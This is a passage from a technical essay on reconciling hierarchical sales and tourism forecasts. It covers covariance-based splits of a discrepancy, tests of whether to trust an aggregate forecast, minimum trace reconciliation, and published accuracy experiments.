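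In their 2022 model, the same researchers inferred the factors from the data, which required slow random sampling. In 2024 they used some of the aggregates, such as total sales, as factors, which is quick. But if the total is the only factor, a product's loading is the slope of its regression on the total. For splitting that total, the loadings are as noisy as the sample shares, so the model saves memory but doesn't solve the problem of short histories. The model also treats the parts specific to each series as uncorrelated, although they must add up to zero once the total is accounted for. For the three products, this would inflate the variance of the sum from 50 to 68, but with 1,000 products the excess is only about 9%.

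The loadings become more reliable if the forecaster gives similar products the same loadings, or starts from a prior guess and updates it slowly from the data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, propose shrinking the sample matrix towards a factor model instead of a diagonal matrix, which would preserve a weak influence common to all the products. Carrara and colleagues report that methods that shrink towards two targets at once either improve little on ordinary shrinkage or take much more computing.

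### Large hierarchies

At 4 bytes per entry, the full matrix takes 40 gigabytes for 100,000 series, 0.4 gigabytes for 10,000 and 4 megabytes for 1,000. Hollyman and colleagues mistakenly give 0.4 gigabytes for 1,000 series. The forecaster can split a single total without storing the matrix by keeping running sums of eᵢu and u². Shrinkage also requires each series' variance.

With m aggregates, the forecaster also has to invert an m × m matrix. For 100,000 base series and 500 aggregates, the covariances with the summed errors take 200 megabytes, and the matrix to invert has 250,000 entries. Full reconciliation has an equivalent shortcut, the "projection" version of the minimum trace method, which inverts only a matrix with one row per adding-up constraint. The best-known formula for the method inverts the covariance matrix of all the series. Girolimetto and colleagues make the projection version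 the default in their software because it is usually faster.

This matters for short histories as well as for speed. A sample covariance matrix has no inverse if there are fewer errors than series, which explains Blagov and Krause's minimum of 13. Splitting one total only requires dividing by the variance of the summed error, so it always gives an answer, though the answer may be bad, as the example with 1,000 products shows.

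In the largest problem in the literature, Wang and colleagues avoided estimating covariances. They reconciled about 4.2 billion forecasts for a large retailer, linked by 47,213 constraints, on a machine with 8 terabytes of memory. A full covariance matrix would take about 70 million terabytes, so they used a diagonal matrix with chosen weights instead of measured variances. They weighted each squared change to a forecast by an importance factor divided by the squared forecast. Dividing by the squared forecast amounts to assuming equal percentage errors. The importance factor was 1 for weekly forecasts of single items, 1,000 for daily forecasts of groups and 50,000 for monthly forecasts of larger categories. They suggest tuning these factors on past forecasts. This approach is reasonable for a problem of that size, but the weights mostly reflect the retailer's confidence in its forecasting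 teams.

### Errors that change or are scarce

Relationships between errors drift. Two products may start to compete, or a new model may forecast one of them better. If the shares come from a fixed window of past months, they react slowly, and the sign of trouble is that the same product is repeatedly left with an error in the same direction as the discrepancy. The simplest remedy is to discount old errors. Every month, the forecaster multiplies the running sums by a number δ slightly below one before adding the new products:

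cᵢ ← δcᵢ + eᵢu, and s ← δs + u².

The share is still cᵢ/s, and the shares add up to one. Hollyman and colleagues use the same idea for their loadings, with monthly discounts between 0.97 and 0.995 on Australian tourism data. An error loses half its weight in 23 months at 0.97 and in 138 months at 0.995.

Faster discounting makes the shares swing more. The summed error enters the formula squared, so one exceptional month can dominate. In the four months of errors used earlier to compute the slopes, the squares add up to 250. A fifth month with a summed error of 30, perhaps because of a strike, would add 900 and largely determine the new shares. Hollyman and colleagues show a real example of swinging weights, though their weights combine forecasts from different levels and don't split a discrepancy. For business travel to Sydney, the weight on the forecast derived from national business travel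 rose sharply in 2015, and the weights on more local forecasts turned negative to compensate. They see this as quick adaptation, but it could equally be noise, and a forecaster should want a reason for such a jump before relying on it. Recomputing the shares with each month left out in turn shows whether a single month is responsible for a swing.

The shortage of past data is worst in economics, where regional figures often appear only once a year. Blagov and Krause estimate the missing quarterly figures from the annual regional data and the quarterly national data, then treat the estimates as the truth when they calculate forecast errors. This quadruples the number of observations. They prove that the resulting covariance matrix approaches the correct one, assuming the estimated quarterly figures are close to the true ones. This is a strong assumption in a short sample, because the same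 model produces both the forecasts and the figures used to judge them, which could make the errors look too small.

When histories have unequal lengths, the forecaster can estimate the covariances from the months that all the series share and the variances from each series' full history. A new product has no past forecast errors, so the forecaster has to use the variance of a similar product, scaled to the new product's expected sales.

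Error variances are also hard to estimate for products that rarely sell. If an item sells on one day in twenty and has a forecast of 0.05 units a day, sixty days of errors include about three sales. If one of these is an order for ten units and the others are for one, the large order accounts for 98% of the estimated variance. Carrara and colleagues, whose method assumes normal errors, stopped at Switzerland's cantons for this reason, although the tourism data also had a breakdown by visitors' country of origin. Hollyman and colleagues leave series with many zeros to a later paper. One practical solution is to combine products that rarely sell into a group large enough to have well-behaved errors. Covariances can then be used to split the discrepancy between groups, and forecast shares, which need no further estimates, to split it within each group.

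### Allowing for a wrong matrix

W is an estimate, but the formulas for the uncertainty after a split treat it as exact, so the resulting ranges are too narrow. Carrara and colleagues correct this by giving the matrix a probability distribution. They start with the covariance matrix of the errors from simple forecasts, such as repeating the value from last month or from the same month last year. Unlike a diagonal target, this matrix includes covariances. They then combine it with the errors of the actual forecasts. The simple matrix counts as a certain number of extra months of data, which they choose by testing how well each month's errors fit a distribution estimated from the other months.

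Averaging over all plausible covariance matrices gives a multivariate t distribution, so the ranges widen when the discrepancy is unusually large. Carrara and colleagues tested the method on overnight stays in the 26 cantons, with between 30 and 60 months of data. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the minimum trace method with ordinary shrinkage, but its 95% ranges contained the actual value 88% of the time, compared with 83% for minimum trace. When they used only the most probable matrix instead of the whole distribution, the ranges became worse again. The method is therefore more useful for deciding how much safety stock to hold than for getting the best single figure.

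Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, try to protect the forecasts as well. Their program draws 5,000 random samples of past months, with repetition, and computes the inverse covariance matrix from each, which gives a range for every entry of the inverse. It then looks for the weight matrix G that minimizes the weighted squared error on past data, using as the weighting whichever inverse matrix within these ranges makes that error largest. They convert this problem into a semidefinite program, a type of optimization over matrices that standard solvers can handle. Solving it took tens of seconds for up to 35 series and would be impractical for very large hierarchies.

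For Walmart stores, the method's average absolute error was 0.74 times that of the unadjusted forecasts, lower than the 0.87 for the minimum trace method. For Australian tourism zones, the method's ratio was 0.84, higher than the 0.57 for minimum trace. Aikawa and colleagues think the method helps where the estimated matrix is far from the true one.

The program puts no restriction on G, not even the unbiasedness condition GS = I. Actual values always add up, so every error in the program is a sum of errors in the base series. An ordinary regression of each base series on all the forecasts minimizes the weighted total of these errors for every permissible weighting, including the worst one. The free regression described in the previous section is therefore a solution however wide the ranges are. It fits 14 coefficients for each Walmart store to 261 weeks of data, but 35 for each tourism zone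 to only 68 quarters. That difference alone could explain why the method did well on the Walmart data and badly on the tourism data, so the experiments don't show that guarding against a wrong W improves forecasts.

The random resampling is useful on its own. A forecaster can resample the months of past errors a few thousand times, keeping each month's errors together, and recompute the shares each time. With 24 months of errors for the three products, product 1's share would mostly fall between about 0.24 and 0.56, so its part of the 15 thousand units could reasonably be anywhere from 3.6 to 8.4 thousand. If the ranges also include the variance shares or the forecast shares, the data can't justify the more complicated split.

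## Deciding how far to trust the aggregate forecast

The covariance split adjusts the starting forecasts to add up exactly to the aggregate forecast, however good the estimate of W is. W describes only the errors of the starting forecasts, so the formula gives the same result whether or not the person who forecast 215 is usually right. To decide how much of the discrepancy to accept, the forecaster also needs a record of the aggregate forecast's errors.

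### When adopting the total in full is right

Let ε = a − â be the error of the aggregate forecast and v its variance. The summed error of the starting forecasts is u, with variance s. Both errors are measured from the same actual total, so

d = u − ε.

A discrepancy of 15 can therefore mean that the starting forecasts are 15 too low, that the aggregate forecast is 15 too high, or something in between. Among guesses of u that are proportional to d, the best is kd, where

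k = Cov(u, d)/Var(d) = (s − c)/(s + v − 2c),

and c is the covariance of u with ε. Adopting the total in full means setting k to 1, which is right only if c = v. That is the same as saying that ε is uncorrelated with d. An aggregate forecast with this property is *efficient*: it already makes full use of what the starting forecasts reveal about the total, so comparing it with them doesn't help anyone predict its error.

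Full trust requires the two sets of forecasts to go wrong together, which can happen because an event nobody foresees, such as an unusually hot July, throws off every forecast of July sales. If the aggregate forecast is efficient, the starting forecasts share its error and have a further error that the discrepancy reveals. The table shows how k depends on c in the running example, where s = 50, if the aggregate forecast has an error variance of 20.

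| Covariance of the two errors, c | k | Best forecast of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 210.7 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 212.0 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 215.0 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 218.8 |

In the last row, the aggregate forecast differs from the sum of the starting forecasts in the right direction, but by too little.

Efficiency concerns only the total. The covariance shares g also have to be the right way to divide it. Write each product's error as eᵢ = gᵢu + rᵢ, where rᵢ is the part that the summed error doesn't explain. The best multiple of d for predicting eᵢ is then

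Cov(eᵢ, d)/Var(d) = kgᵢ + Cov(rᵢ, d)/Var(d).

The last term is zero if the discrepancy gives information about the mix of errors only through their sum. This is the linear version of West and Harrison's assumption, described earlier, which Hollyman and colleagues state as conditional independence. We call an aggregate forecast with this property *neutral about the mix*.

An efficient forecast needn't be neutral, as the earlier promotion example shows. Suppose the sales director adds up the starting forecasts, then adds the expected effect of promotions, which only involve product 2 and which the product forecasters don't hear about. If these effects are unrelated to everything else, the discrepancy is the promotion effect, and the forecast of the total is efficient, with k = 1. But the right shares are 0, 1 and 0 instead of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.

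### Testing the aggregate forecast

The forecaster can check both properties with one set of regressions. She collects past starting forecasts, aggregate forecasts and actual sales at the horizon of interest, subtracts the averages, and regresses each product's error on the discrepancy. The slopes add up to k because the products' errors add up to u. If the aggregate forecast is efficient and neutral, the slopes will match the covariance shares and add up to one, apart from sampling noise.

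The simplest form of the efficiency test is to regress the aggregate forecast's error on the discrepancy, which gives a slope of k − 1. This shows whether the aggregate forecast has tended to be too high in months when it exceeded the sum of the starting forecasts. A separate test, for neutrality, is to regress each product's error on both the summed error and the discrepancy. If neutrality holds, the coefficient on the discrepancy should be about zero for every product.

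Suppose now that the errors of the aggregate forecast are independent of those of the starting forecasts, with v = 20. The discrepancy has a variance of 50 + 20 = 70. The covariances of the products' errors with it are the row sums of W, which are 20, 30 and 0, so the slopes are

20/70 ≈ 0.29, 30/70 ≈ 0.43, and 0.

The weights are in the same proportions as the covariance shares but add up to only 0.71. The best adjustment for the discrepancy of 15 raises product 1 by 4.29 and product 2 by 6.43, giving forecasts of 104.29, 66.43 and 40. The revised total is 210.71, and its error variance is 14.3, compared with 20 for the aggregate forecast alone.

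With 24 months of data, the standard error of k in this example is about 0.09, so an estimate near 0.71 would be fairly strong evidence against adopting the total in full. With only a year of data, a forecaster often could not tell whether k is below one. Even so, adopting the total in full is better than ignoring it if k is above one half, its value when the aggregate forecast and the sum of the starting forecasts are equally accurate. Here, full adoption lowers the sum of the products' error variances from 44 to 28.4, and partial adoption lowers it to 25.4, so full adoption provides most of the benefit and is simpler.

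Past discrepancies provide a quick cross-check. Their variance should be s − v if the aggregate forecast is efficient and s + v if the errors are independent. In the example, typical discrepancies would be 5.5 thousand units in the first case and 8.4 thousand in the second.

In-sample errors are especially misleading in these tests. If the total has an elaborate model and each product has a simple one, the aggregate forecast will look more accurate than it is, and k will be too high.

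The next step depends on how the slopes fail. If they add up to about one but differ clearly from the covariance shares, as they would with the promotions, the forecaster can keep the total and use the slopes as the shares. If they are in the right proportions but add up to less than one, the forecaster can adjust only part of the way toward the aggregate forecast, or improve that forecast itself. *Combining disaggregate forecasts or combining disaggregate information to forecast an aggregate* proposes adding the component variables to the aggregate's own model instead of adding up separate forecasts of the components. This makes the total forecast more likely to pass the efficiency test, although a model with many components needs a way to select or condense them.

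### Adopting part of the total

West and Harrison allow for partial adoption with a single number ρ between 0 and 1. As Hollyman and colleagues present the method, the forecaster first revises the total and then splits the revised figure. The revised total has

mean 1′b̂ + ρd and variance (1 − ρ²)s + ρ²v.

The forecaster ignores the aggregate forecast at ρ = 0 and adopts it completely at ρ = 1. The forecaster uses the covariance shares to divide ρd instead of d. Setting ρ to the estimated k of 5/7 gives the total of 210.71 again. If there is no record to estimate k from, perhaps because the sales director is new, the forecaster can choose ρ by judgement and revise it as results come in.

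The variance formula needs more care, because with ρ = 5/7 it gives 34.7, although the error variance of the revised total is only 14.3 if the two sets of errors are independent. The formula suits someone who has been given a forecast with a stated uncertainty and doesn't fully trust either one. It was not designed for pooling two independent measurements. If v and s are both 50, it gives 50 for every value of ρ, whereas averaging two independent forecasts of equal quality would halve the variance. A forecaster with a good record of past errors should use the variance of the regression's residuals.

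In their 2022 paper, Hollyman and colleagues estimated ρ from data. In 2024 they set it to 1 and decided how far to trust the aggregate forecast in a later step, when combining forecasts derived from different levels.

### Letting the total move

Full reconciliation treats the aggregate forecast as one more uncertain figure. Suppose again that its errors are independent of the rest. If x is the column of changes to the starting forecasts and y is the change to the aggregate forecast, the problem is to minimize

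x′W⁻¹x + y²/v

subject to the adjusted figures adding up, 1′x = d + y. The solution is

x = W1 × d/(s + v) and y = −v × d/(s + v).

In the example, the products rise by 4.29, 6.43 and 0, and the total falls by 4.29, to 210.71. The regression gives the same values. When v = 0, the total stays fixed and the formula becomes the covariance split.

Di Fonzo and Girolimetto work out the version that uses only variances. Each forecast absorbs a share of the discrepancy proportional to its variance, and the total moves in the opposite direction from the products. With variances of 16, 25 and 3 for the products and 20 for the total, the products rise by about 3.8, 5.9 and 0.7, and the total falls by 4.7, to 210.3. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto also show that the adjusted total is a weighted average of the direct forecast and the sum of the starting forecasts. With the full W, the weights are 50/70 on the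 direct forecast of 215 and 20/70 on the sum of 200.

The minimum trace method reaches the same place from a different direction. Let V be the covariance matrix of the errors of all the input forecasts, aggregates included. Subject to GS = I, the method minimizes the trace of the adjusted forecasts' error covariance matrix, which is the sum of their error variances. The answer is

G = (S′V⁻¹S)⁻¹S′V⁻¹.

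If V includes the covariances between the aggregate forecast's errors and those of the other forecasts, this formula allows for any value of c. It leaves the total at 215 when the aggregate forecast is efficient, and gives product 2 the whole discrepancy in the promotion example. Nguyen and colleagues showed that when V comes from the sample of past errors, the formula is the regression of those errors on past discrepancies. So a forecaster who runs the test and uses the estimated slopes is doing minimum trace reconciliation.

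This equivalence suggests a simpler way to stabilize the method. The usual approach shrinks the entries of V, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that the regression has only one explanatory variable per aggregate, so it is enough to stabilize the variances and covariances of the discrepancies. With a single total, only the variance of d needs stabilizing. Increasing this variance lowers all the slopes by the same percentage and pulls the forecasts towards the starting forecasts. If past experience favours the aggregate forecast, it makes more sense to shrink the slopes towards the covariance shares.

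Giving the total more weight than the products does not change the result, even if the total matters far more to the company. Ando and Narita (2022), in *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation*, consider a forecast of GDP and its parts (consumption, investment, government spending and net exports) in which errors in GDP carry extra weight. They minimize the weighted sum of variances over G, using Lagrange multipliers for the condition GS = I, and the weights drop out of the solution. The method can minimize the variance of each series separately because the best guess of a sum is the sum of the best guesses. If V is right, 210.71 is the best forecast of the total even for someone who cares only about the total.

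A badly estimated V is therefore a reason to hold the total fixed, but the total's importance alone is not. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which reconciliation improved forecasts overall but made the forecast of the total worse, and they note that practitioners often care most about that forecast. Reconciliation shouldn't make the total's forecast worse on average if the covariances are correct and the inputs are unbiased.

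### Holding chosen forecasts fixed

When a hierarchy has levels between the total and the component series, a forecaster can keep the total forecast unchanged and still use the forecasts at those levels. The covariance split for a single total ignores them. Zhang and colleagues' method holds any permitted set of forecasts fixed and adjusts all the others together, using the forecast errors at every level.

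Take the hierarchy in which X = A + B and Y = C + D + E, with forecasts of 215 for the total, 120 for X, 80 for Y, and 60, 40, 40, 25 and 15 for the base series. Suppose the errors are uncorrelated, with variances of 20 for X and for Y, 10 for A, B and C, 6 for D and 4 for E. Holding the total at 215, the calculation goes as follows:

1. There are two forecasts of X, the direct one of 120 and the sum of A and B, which is 100. Both have an error variance of 20, so the best combination is 110, with a variance of 10. For Y, both forecasts are 80, and the combined variance is again 10.
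2. The combined forecasts add up to 190, which is 25 short of the total. Since they are equally uncertain, each rises by 12.5, to 122.5 and 92.5.
3. A and B now have to add up to 122.5 instead of 100, so each rises by 11.25. C, D and E share an increase of 12.5 in proportion to their variances, which gives them 6.25, 3.75 and 2.5.

A covariance split that used only the total and the base series would have put X at 117.5 and Y at 97.5. Including the separate forecast of X moves 5 thousand units from Y to X.

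No fixed series may be computable from the other fixed series, so their rows in the summing matrix S must be linearly independent. Zhang and colleagues express this condition using a basis, a set of series from which all the others can be computed. A set with as many members as there are base series is a valid basis if its rows of S form an invertible matrix, and the forecaster can fix any part of a valid basis. In the example, the forecaster can fix the total, X and A, since no two of them determine the third. The forecaster can fix X, A and B only if their forecasts already add up, and the same is true of the total, X and Y.

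The forecaster finds the solution by writing every series in terms of a basis that contains the fixed ones, substituting the fixed values, and solving a weighted least squares problem for the rest. Zhang and colleagues state the problem with the inverse of the whole covariance matrix V, but their solution uses only the covariances among the free forecasts, those that are not fixed. The stated problem and the published solution agree if the errors of the fixed forecasts are uncorrelated with those of the free ones. They differ in the promotion example, where the stated problem gives product 2 the whole discrepancy and the published solution gives it 60%. A forecaster with good estimates of the covariances between fixed and free errors should use them, by replacing the covariance matrix of the free forecasts' errors with their conditional covariance matrix given the fixed forecasts' errors.

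### Combining splits from several levels

Estimating V for a large hierarchy is difficult. In 2021, Hollyman and colleagues proposed averaging over levels, which avoids much of that work. The average gives each level's split equal weight and counts the unadjusted starting forecasts as one more level. In each set of forecasts, the components sum to their aggregates, so the averaged forecasts do too.

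With the same five base series and variances, the calculation is:

| Forecasts kept | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 68.75 | 48.75 | 48.75 | 30.25 | 18.50 | 215 |
| X and Y | 70 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 200 |
| Base series | 60 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 180 |
| Average | 66.25 | 46.25 | 42.92 | 26.75 | 16.17 | 198.33 |

Di Fonzo and Girolimetto point out that the averaged total weights the three available forecasts equally, regardless of their uncertainty. This wastes information if the direct forecast of 215 is by far the most accurate. They suggest leaving the unadjusted starting forecasts out of the average because those make no use of the aggregate forecasts. The average total would then be 207.5. With only one level above the base series, this change would leave nothing to average, and the method would become an ordinary split of the discrepancy.

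Equal weights often reduce accuracy less than one might expect. The next table compares the choices for the same three products when the aggregate forecast has independent errors with a variance of 20.

| Method | Forecasts | Total | Error variance of the total | Sum of the products' error variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecasts | 100, 60, 40 | 200 | 50 | 44 |
| Covariance split | 106, 69, 40 | 215 | 20 | 28.4 |
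| Equal-weight average | 103, 64.5, 40 | 207.5 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Minimum trace | 104.3, 66.4, 40 | 210.7 | 14.3 | 25.4 |

The equal-weight average beats full adoption here and doesn't require an estimate of v. It would do worse than full adoption if v were below about 17, or if the aggregate forecast were efficient. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto note that in the original application, the starting forecasts used in the splits came from a different model than the unadjusted forecasts included in the average. Some of the benefit of averaging may therefore come from combining two models, which a forecaster could do without any hierarchy.

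In their 2024 paper, Hollyman and colleagues go a step further and estimate the weights from data. They start with a baseline model of the base series, which supplies starting forecasts and a covariance matrix. They accept each aggregate forecast in full and use the covariances to split it among the base series, which gives each series one derived forecast from each level. They then regress actual outcomes on the baseline and derived forecasts, using only forecasts made before the outcomes were known. The resulting weights serve the same purpose as ρ. For the three products, the one set of derived forecasts would be 106, 69 and 40, and giving it a weight of 5/7 would reproduce the minimum trace result.

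To keep this regression manageable, each base series uses only the forecasts of aggregates that contain it. For the Australian tourism data, with 304 base series, 525 series in all and eight levels, that means 2,432 weights instead of the 159,600 in a full minimum trace matrix. The weights start near zero, with a standard deviation of 6.25 percentage points, so the forecaster ignores the outside forecasts until they have proved useful. In one version, the weights of different series are also pulled towards a common average, because individual base series are too noisy to support separate weights. The regression includes the errors of the aggregates as well as those of the base series, so it penalises weights that produce good regional forecasts but a poor national total.

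The weights also drift over time, as in the earlier example of business travel to Sydney. For holiday travel to the north coast of New South Wales, they stayed low in the years before about 2010, while the baseline model seems to have been doing well enough alone. Drifting weights are useful if the quality of the aggregate forecast really changes, for example when a new team takes over. For a single total with a few years of history, a fixed k is probably safer.

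Nguyen and colleagues drop the idea of a discrepancy. Their information combination method is the free regression from the discussion of unbiasedness, usually with shrinkage, so it can use information in the forecasts themselves, not only in the gaps between them.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a finance ministry that uses the schedule of government payments for the next four quarters to forecast government spending. A central bank knows that changes in interest rates take two quarters to affect investment and builds that into its investment forecast. Each forecast contains outside information that could improve the others. But a rise in the ministry's forecast changes the discrepancy in the same way as an equal rise in the investment forecast made for no good reason, so minimum trace treats the two cases alike. A regression on the individual forecasts can give the ministry's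 figure more weight, and it can improve forecasts even when they already add up.

The regression results add up even though no constraint forces them to. Least squares coefficients are linear in the series being explained, so if every equation uses the same explanatory variables, the coefficients for the total equal the sum of the coefficients for the parts. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this also holds for ridge regression, provided that all the equations use the same amount of shrinkage. It also holds for a form of lasso that keeps or drops each forecast for all the equations at once, which can remove a poor forecast of the total entirely. A forecaster can add other forecasts to the explanatory variables, such as rival forecasts of the same total.

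### When the total stays fixed regardless

Sometimes the company won't accept 210.71, most clearly when it already knows the total, for instance because the factory can make only 215 thousand units and has orders for all of them. Then v is close to zero, k is close to one, and the covariance split is right on statistical grounds.

An expert's adjustment is another good reason. If the sales director raised the total to 215 after hearing about a large new contract, the slopes estimated from ordinary months don't apply to this forecast. Zhang and colleagues suggest holding such figures fixed, including the forecasts of important products that experts have adjusted. If the contract is for product 2, the director should also adjust the forecast for product 2, as with a promotion. If the company archives the forecasts from before and after each adjustment, after a couple of years it can run the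 efficiency test on the adjusted months alone to check whether it should accept its experts' figures unchanged.

An agreed budget is different, because departments need figures that add up to it whether or not anyone believes it. The evidence supports forecasts of 104.29, 66.43 and 40 thousand units. The forecaster can treat the remaining 4.29 thousand separately, since they are there only because the budget is 215 thousand. How to divide them is a decision that depends on which errors would do the most harm, as in West's treatment of imposed totals. The weights now matter, because with a fixed total a lower forecast for one product means a higher one for another.

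If squared errors matter equally for all three products, each should take a third of the remainder, giving about 105.7, 67.9 and 41.4. The error variances then sum to 27.3, compared with 28.4 for the covariance split. The difference is small enough that a company that wants one simple rule can use the covariance split for the whole 15. It should still keep the unconstrained forecasts for decisions that don't have to match the budget, such as how much stock to order.

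## What the accuracy experiments found

Most of the comparisons so far have used invented products with known error covariances. With real data, forecasters have to estimate the covariances from short histories, and their starting forecasts are often biased. Experiments on tourism, retail sales and web traffic give some idea of how accurate the splits are under those conditions. The differences between methods are mostly small, and none of these experiments measures the accuracy of the plain covariance split, with covariances included, on real data.

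### Relative mean squared error

A mean squared error depends on the size of the series, so averaging it over a country and its regions mostly measures the country. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto therefore use ratios. For each series they divide a method's mean squared error by that of the unreconciled forecast, which comes from the series' own model and needn't add up with the others. Then they take the geometric mean of the n ratios:

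(r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n).

In a geometric mean, halving one error and doubling another cancel out. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 average to 1, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25. A score of 0.99 means squared errors are 1% lower, so the typical error is only about 0.5% smaller.

Every series, however small, has the same weight in this score. Nguyen and colleagues instead average the raw squared errors, and in their tourism data the national series contributes about half of the sum over 112 series. A method can score well on one measure and very badly on the other, as equal weighting does below.

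### Two top-down splits on Australian tourism

Di Fonzo and Girolimetto reran an experiment from the 2021 paper by Hollyman and colleagues. The data are monthly counts of nights that Australians spent away from home, from January 1998 to December 2016. The counts are split by region and purpose of travel (holidays, visits to friends and relatives, business, other), which gives 304 base series and 221 aggregates. In each run, they fitted exponential smoothing models, which weight recent months more heavily than older ones, to 96 months of data and forecast the next 12 months. They moved the window forward one month after each run, for a total of 132 runs. The table shows relative mean squared errors averaged over the 12 horizons.

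| Method | All 525 series | Aggregates | Base series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreconciled forecasts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom-up | 0.9985 | 0.9965 | 1.0000 |
| Historical shares of the total | 0.9944 | 0.9714 | 1.0115 |
| Discrepancy split by variances | 0.9935 | 0.9705 | 1.0105 |
| Full reconciliation, equal weights | 1.0790 | 1.0015 | 1.1390 |
| Full reconciliation, variances only | 0.9818 | 0.9633 | 0.9955 |
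| Minimum trace with shrinkage | 0.9763 | 0.9563 | 0.9910 |
| Average over levels | 0.9713 | 0.9468 | 0.9896 |

Both top-down splits improve the forecasts of the aggregates by about 3% and make those of the base series about 1% worse than the forecasts from the series' own models. The two splits nearly tie because they are almost the same method here. The split by variances started from seasonal averages, such as a series' average over past Julys. The historical shares were also specific to the month, and a pooled July share is a series' average July figure divided by the average July total. Multiplying that share by the forecast of the total scales the series' seasonal average up or down. Both methods therefore start from the same forecasts and differ only in whether they divide the discrepancy between the total's forecast and the sum of these averages in proportion to variance or to size.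 This difference changed the squared error by 0.1%, and at 12 months the order reversed, with 0.9785 for historical shares and 0.9797 for the split by variances.

This experiment used only variances as weights, so it didn't test the covariance split. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto leave the full covariance matrix to future research.

The starting forecasts made more difference. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto repeated the split with exponential smoothing forecasts of the base series in place of the seasonal averages, this time ruling out negative forecasts:

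| Starting forecasts | Base series before the split | Base series after | Aggregates before | Aggregates after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal averages | 1.0200 | 1.0101 | 1.0213 | 0.9699 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.9998 | 0.9981 | 0.9963 | 0.9883 |

For the base series, starting from exponential smoothing instead of seasonal averages improves accuracy by about 1.2%, more than the split itself does in either row. But for the aggregates, seasonal averages are less accurate than exponential smoothing before the split and clearly more accurate after it. A plausible reason is that an average over eight years misses a general rise in travel, which makes all the starting forecasts too low, and the forecast of the total corrects this shared error. Exponential smoothing already follows the rise, and its remaining errors are more specific to each series, so the forecast of the total corrects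 less of them.

The gain for the base series in the second row is under 0.2%, and theory predicts little more. If 304 forecasts had equal and uncorrelated errors, even knowing their total exactly would reduce each error variance by only 1/304, or about 0.3%.

The split by variances produced at least one negative forecast in 84 of the 132 runs, and in the worst run 47 of the 525 forecasts were negative. Exponential smoothing itself produced negative forecasts in 114 runs, but never for more than 8 series. Historical shares produced none. Ruling out negative forecasts lowered the split's overall score slightly, from 0.9935 to 0.9930, so the condition did not reduce accuracy here.

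The average over levels has the best score in the first table, but it combined two models of the base series while minimum trace used one. With exponential smoothing throughout, it scored 0.9799, worse than minimum trace's 0.9752. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto then ran each method once with each model and averaged the two results. Minimum trace improved to 0.9684, and an average over the aggregate levels alone improved to 0.9596, the best figure in their paper. For a forecaster with time for only one improvement, adding a second model of the base series is probably the best choice.

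### Keeping the total or letting it move

Full reconciliation did better in the tourism table, but those results are averaged over 525 series and don't show the error for the total alone. Zhang and colleagues report each level separately. In each of 1,000 simulations, they generated 324 months of data for a total, two intermediate series and four base series, and used the last 24 months as a test. In one version, they forecast every series with exponential smoothing. In the other, they used ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and past errors, for the series below the total. The ARIMA models did worse on these data. The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) with shrinkage covariances.

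| Models below the total | Method | Total | Base series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | Unreconciled | 21.40 | 7.17 |
| | Full reconciliation | 21.40 | 7.14 |
| | Total held fixed | 21.40 | 7.14 |
| ARIMA | Unreconciled | 21.40 | 7.70 |
| | Full reconciliation | 22.10 | 7.63 |
| | Total held fixed | 21.40 | 7.53 |

Holding the total's forecast fixed made no visible difference when the lower-level models were as good as the model for the total. When the lower-level models were weak, full reconciliation made the total's forecast less accurate, which in turn made the base-series forecasts less accurate. In a further simulation with noisier base series and ARIMA models, full reconciliation raised the total's error from 21.21 to 21.97. The base-series error was 8.71 with full reconciliation and 8.60 with the total's forecast held fixed.

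Full reconciliation wouldn't have done this with the right covariances. Perhaps the ARIMA models' past errors made them look more reliable than they were over the next two years. Zhang and colleagues built these simulations with a strong model for the total and weak models for the component series. The simulations therefore show that keeping the total forecast fixed can help, but not how often a real company has a strong model for the total and weak ones for the components.

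Their retail data show the opposite. They took daily sales of 1,905 food items in 40 subcategories at a Chinese online retailer and forecast sales during eight promotions. They held fixed the forecasts for the total, the items that rarely sell, and the items with more than a year of history, so only the forecasts for the subcategories and the newer items could change. The errors are mean absolute errors divided by the typical error of a simple forecast on past data. In this table, the weights are variances from earlier promotions, and forecasts can't be negative.

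| Series | Unreconciled | Chosen forecasts held fixed | Full reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Subcategories | 2.66 | 2.47 | 2.40 |
| Newer items | 2.04 | 1.88 | 1.83 |
| Items with a long history | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| Items that rarely sell | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.52 |

The total's error was 2.94 when the total was fixed and between 2.72 and 2.77 when it could move, except with equal weights, which barely changed the error. So the item forecasts contained information about promotions that the total's own forecast lacked. But full reconciliation made the forecasts of rarely sold items much worse, and Zhang and colleagues emphasise that result when they recommend their method. The experiment fixes the total and hundreds of items at once, so it can't separate the effect of fixing the total from that of fixing the items. The figures suggest fixing the established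 and rarely sold items while letting the total move, which the paper doesn't try.

Fixing so many forecasts also makes the weights more important, because the whole adjustment falls on the few that remain. With equal weights and no rule against negative forecasts, the newer items' error rose from 2.04 to 8.98.

Nguyen and colleagues returned to Australian tourism, using data up to December 2019 and a hierarchy of 112 series divided only by geography. They fitted models to 120-month windows. The table shows the percentage change in mean squared error from the unreconciled forecasts, averaged over the 12 months ahead, so negative figures are improvements.

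| Method | National, ARIMA | Regions, ARIMA | National, exponential smoothing | Regions, exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +59.1 | 0 | +34.4 | 0 |
| Full reconciliation, variances only | +28.2 | −4.0 | +15.7 | −2.6 |
| Minimum trace with shrinkage | +16.1 | −5.7 | +10.4 | −3.2 |
| Full reconciliation, equal weights | +0.7 | −4.8 | −0.4 | −2.9 |

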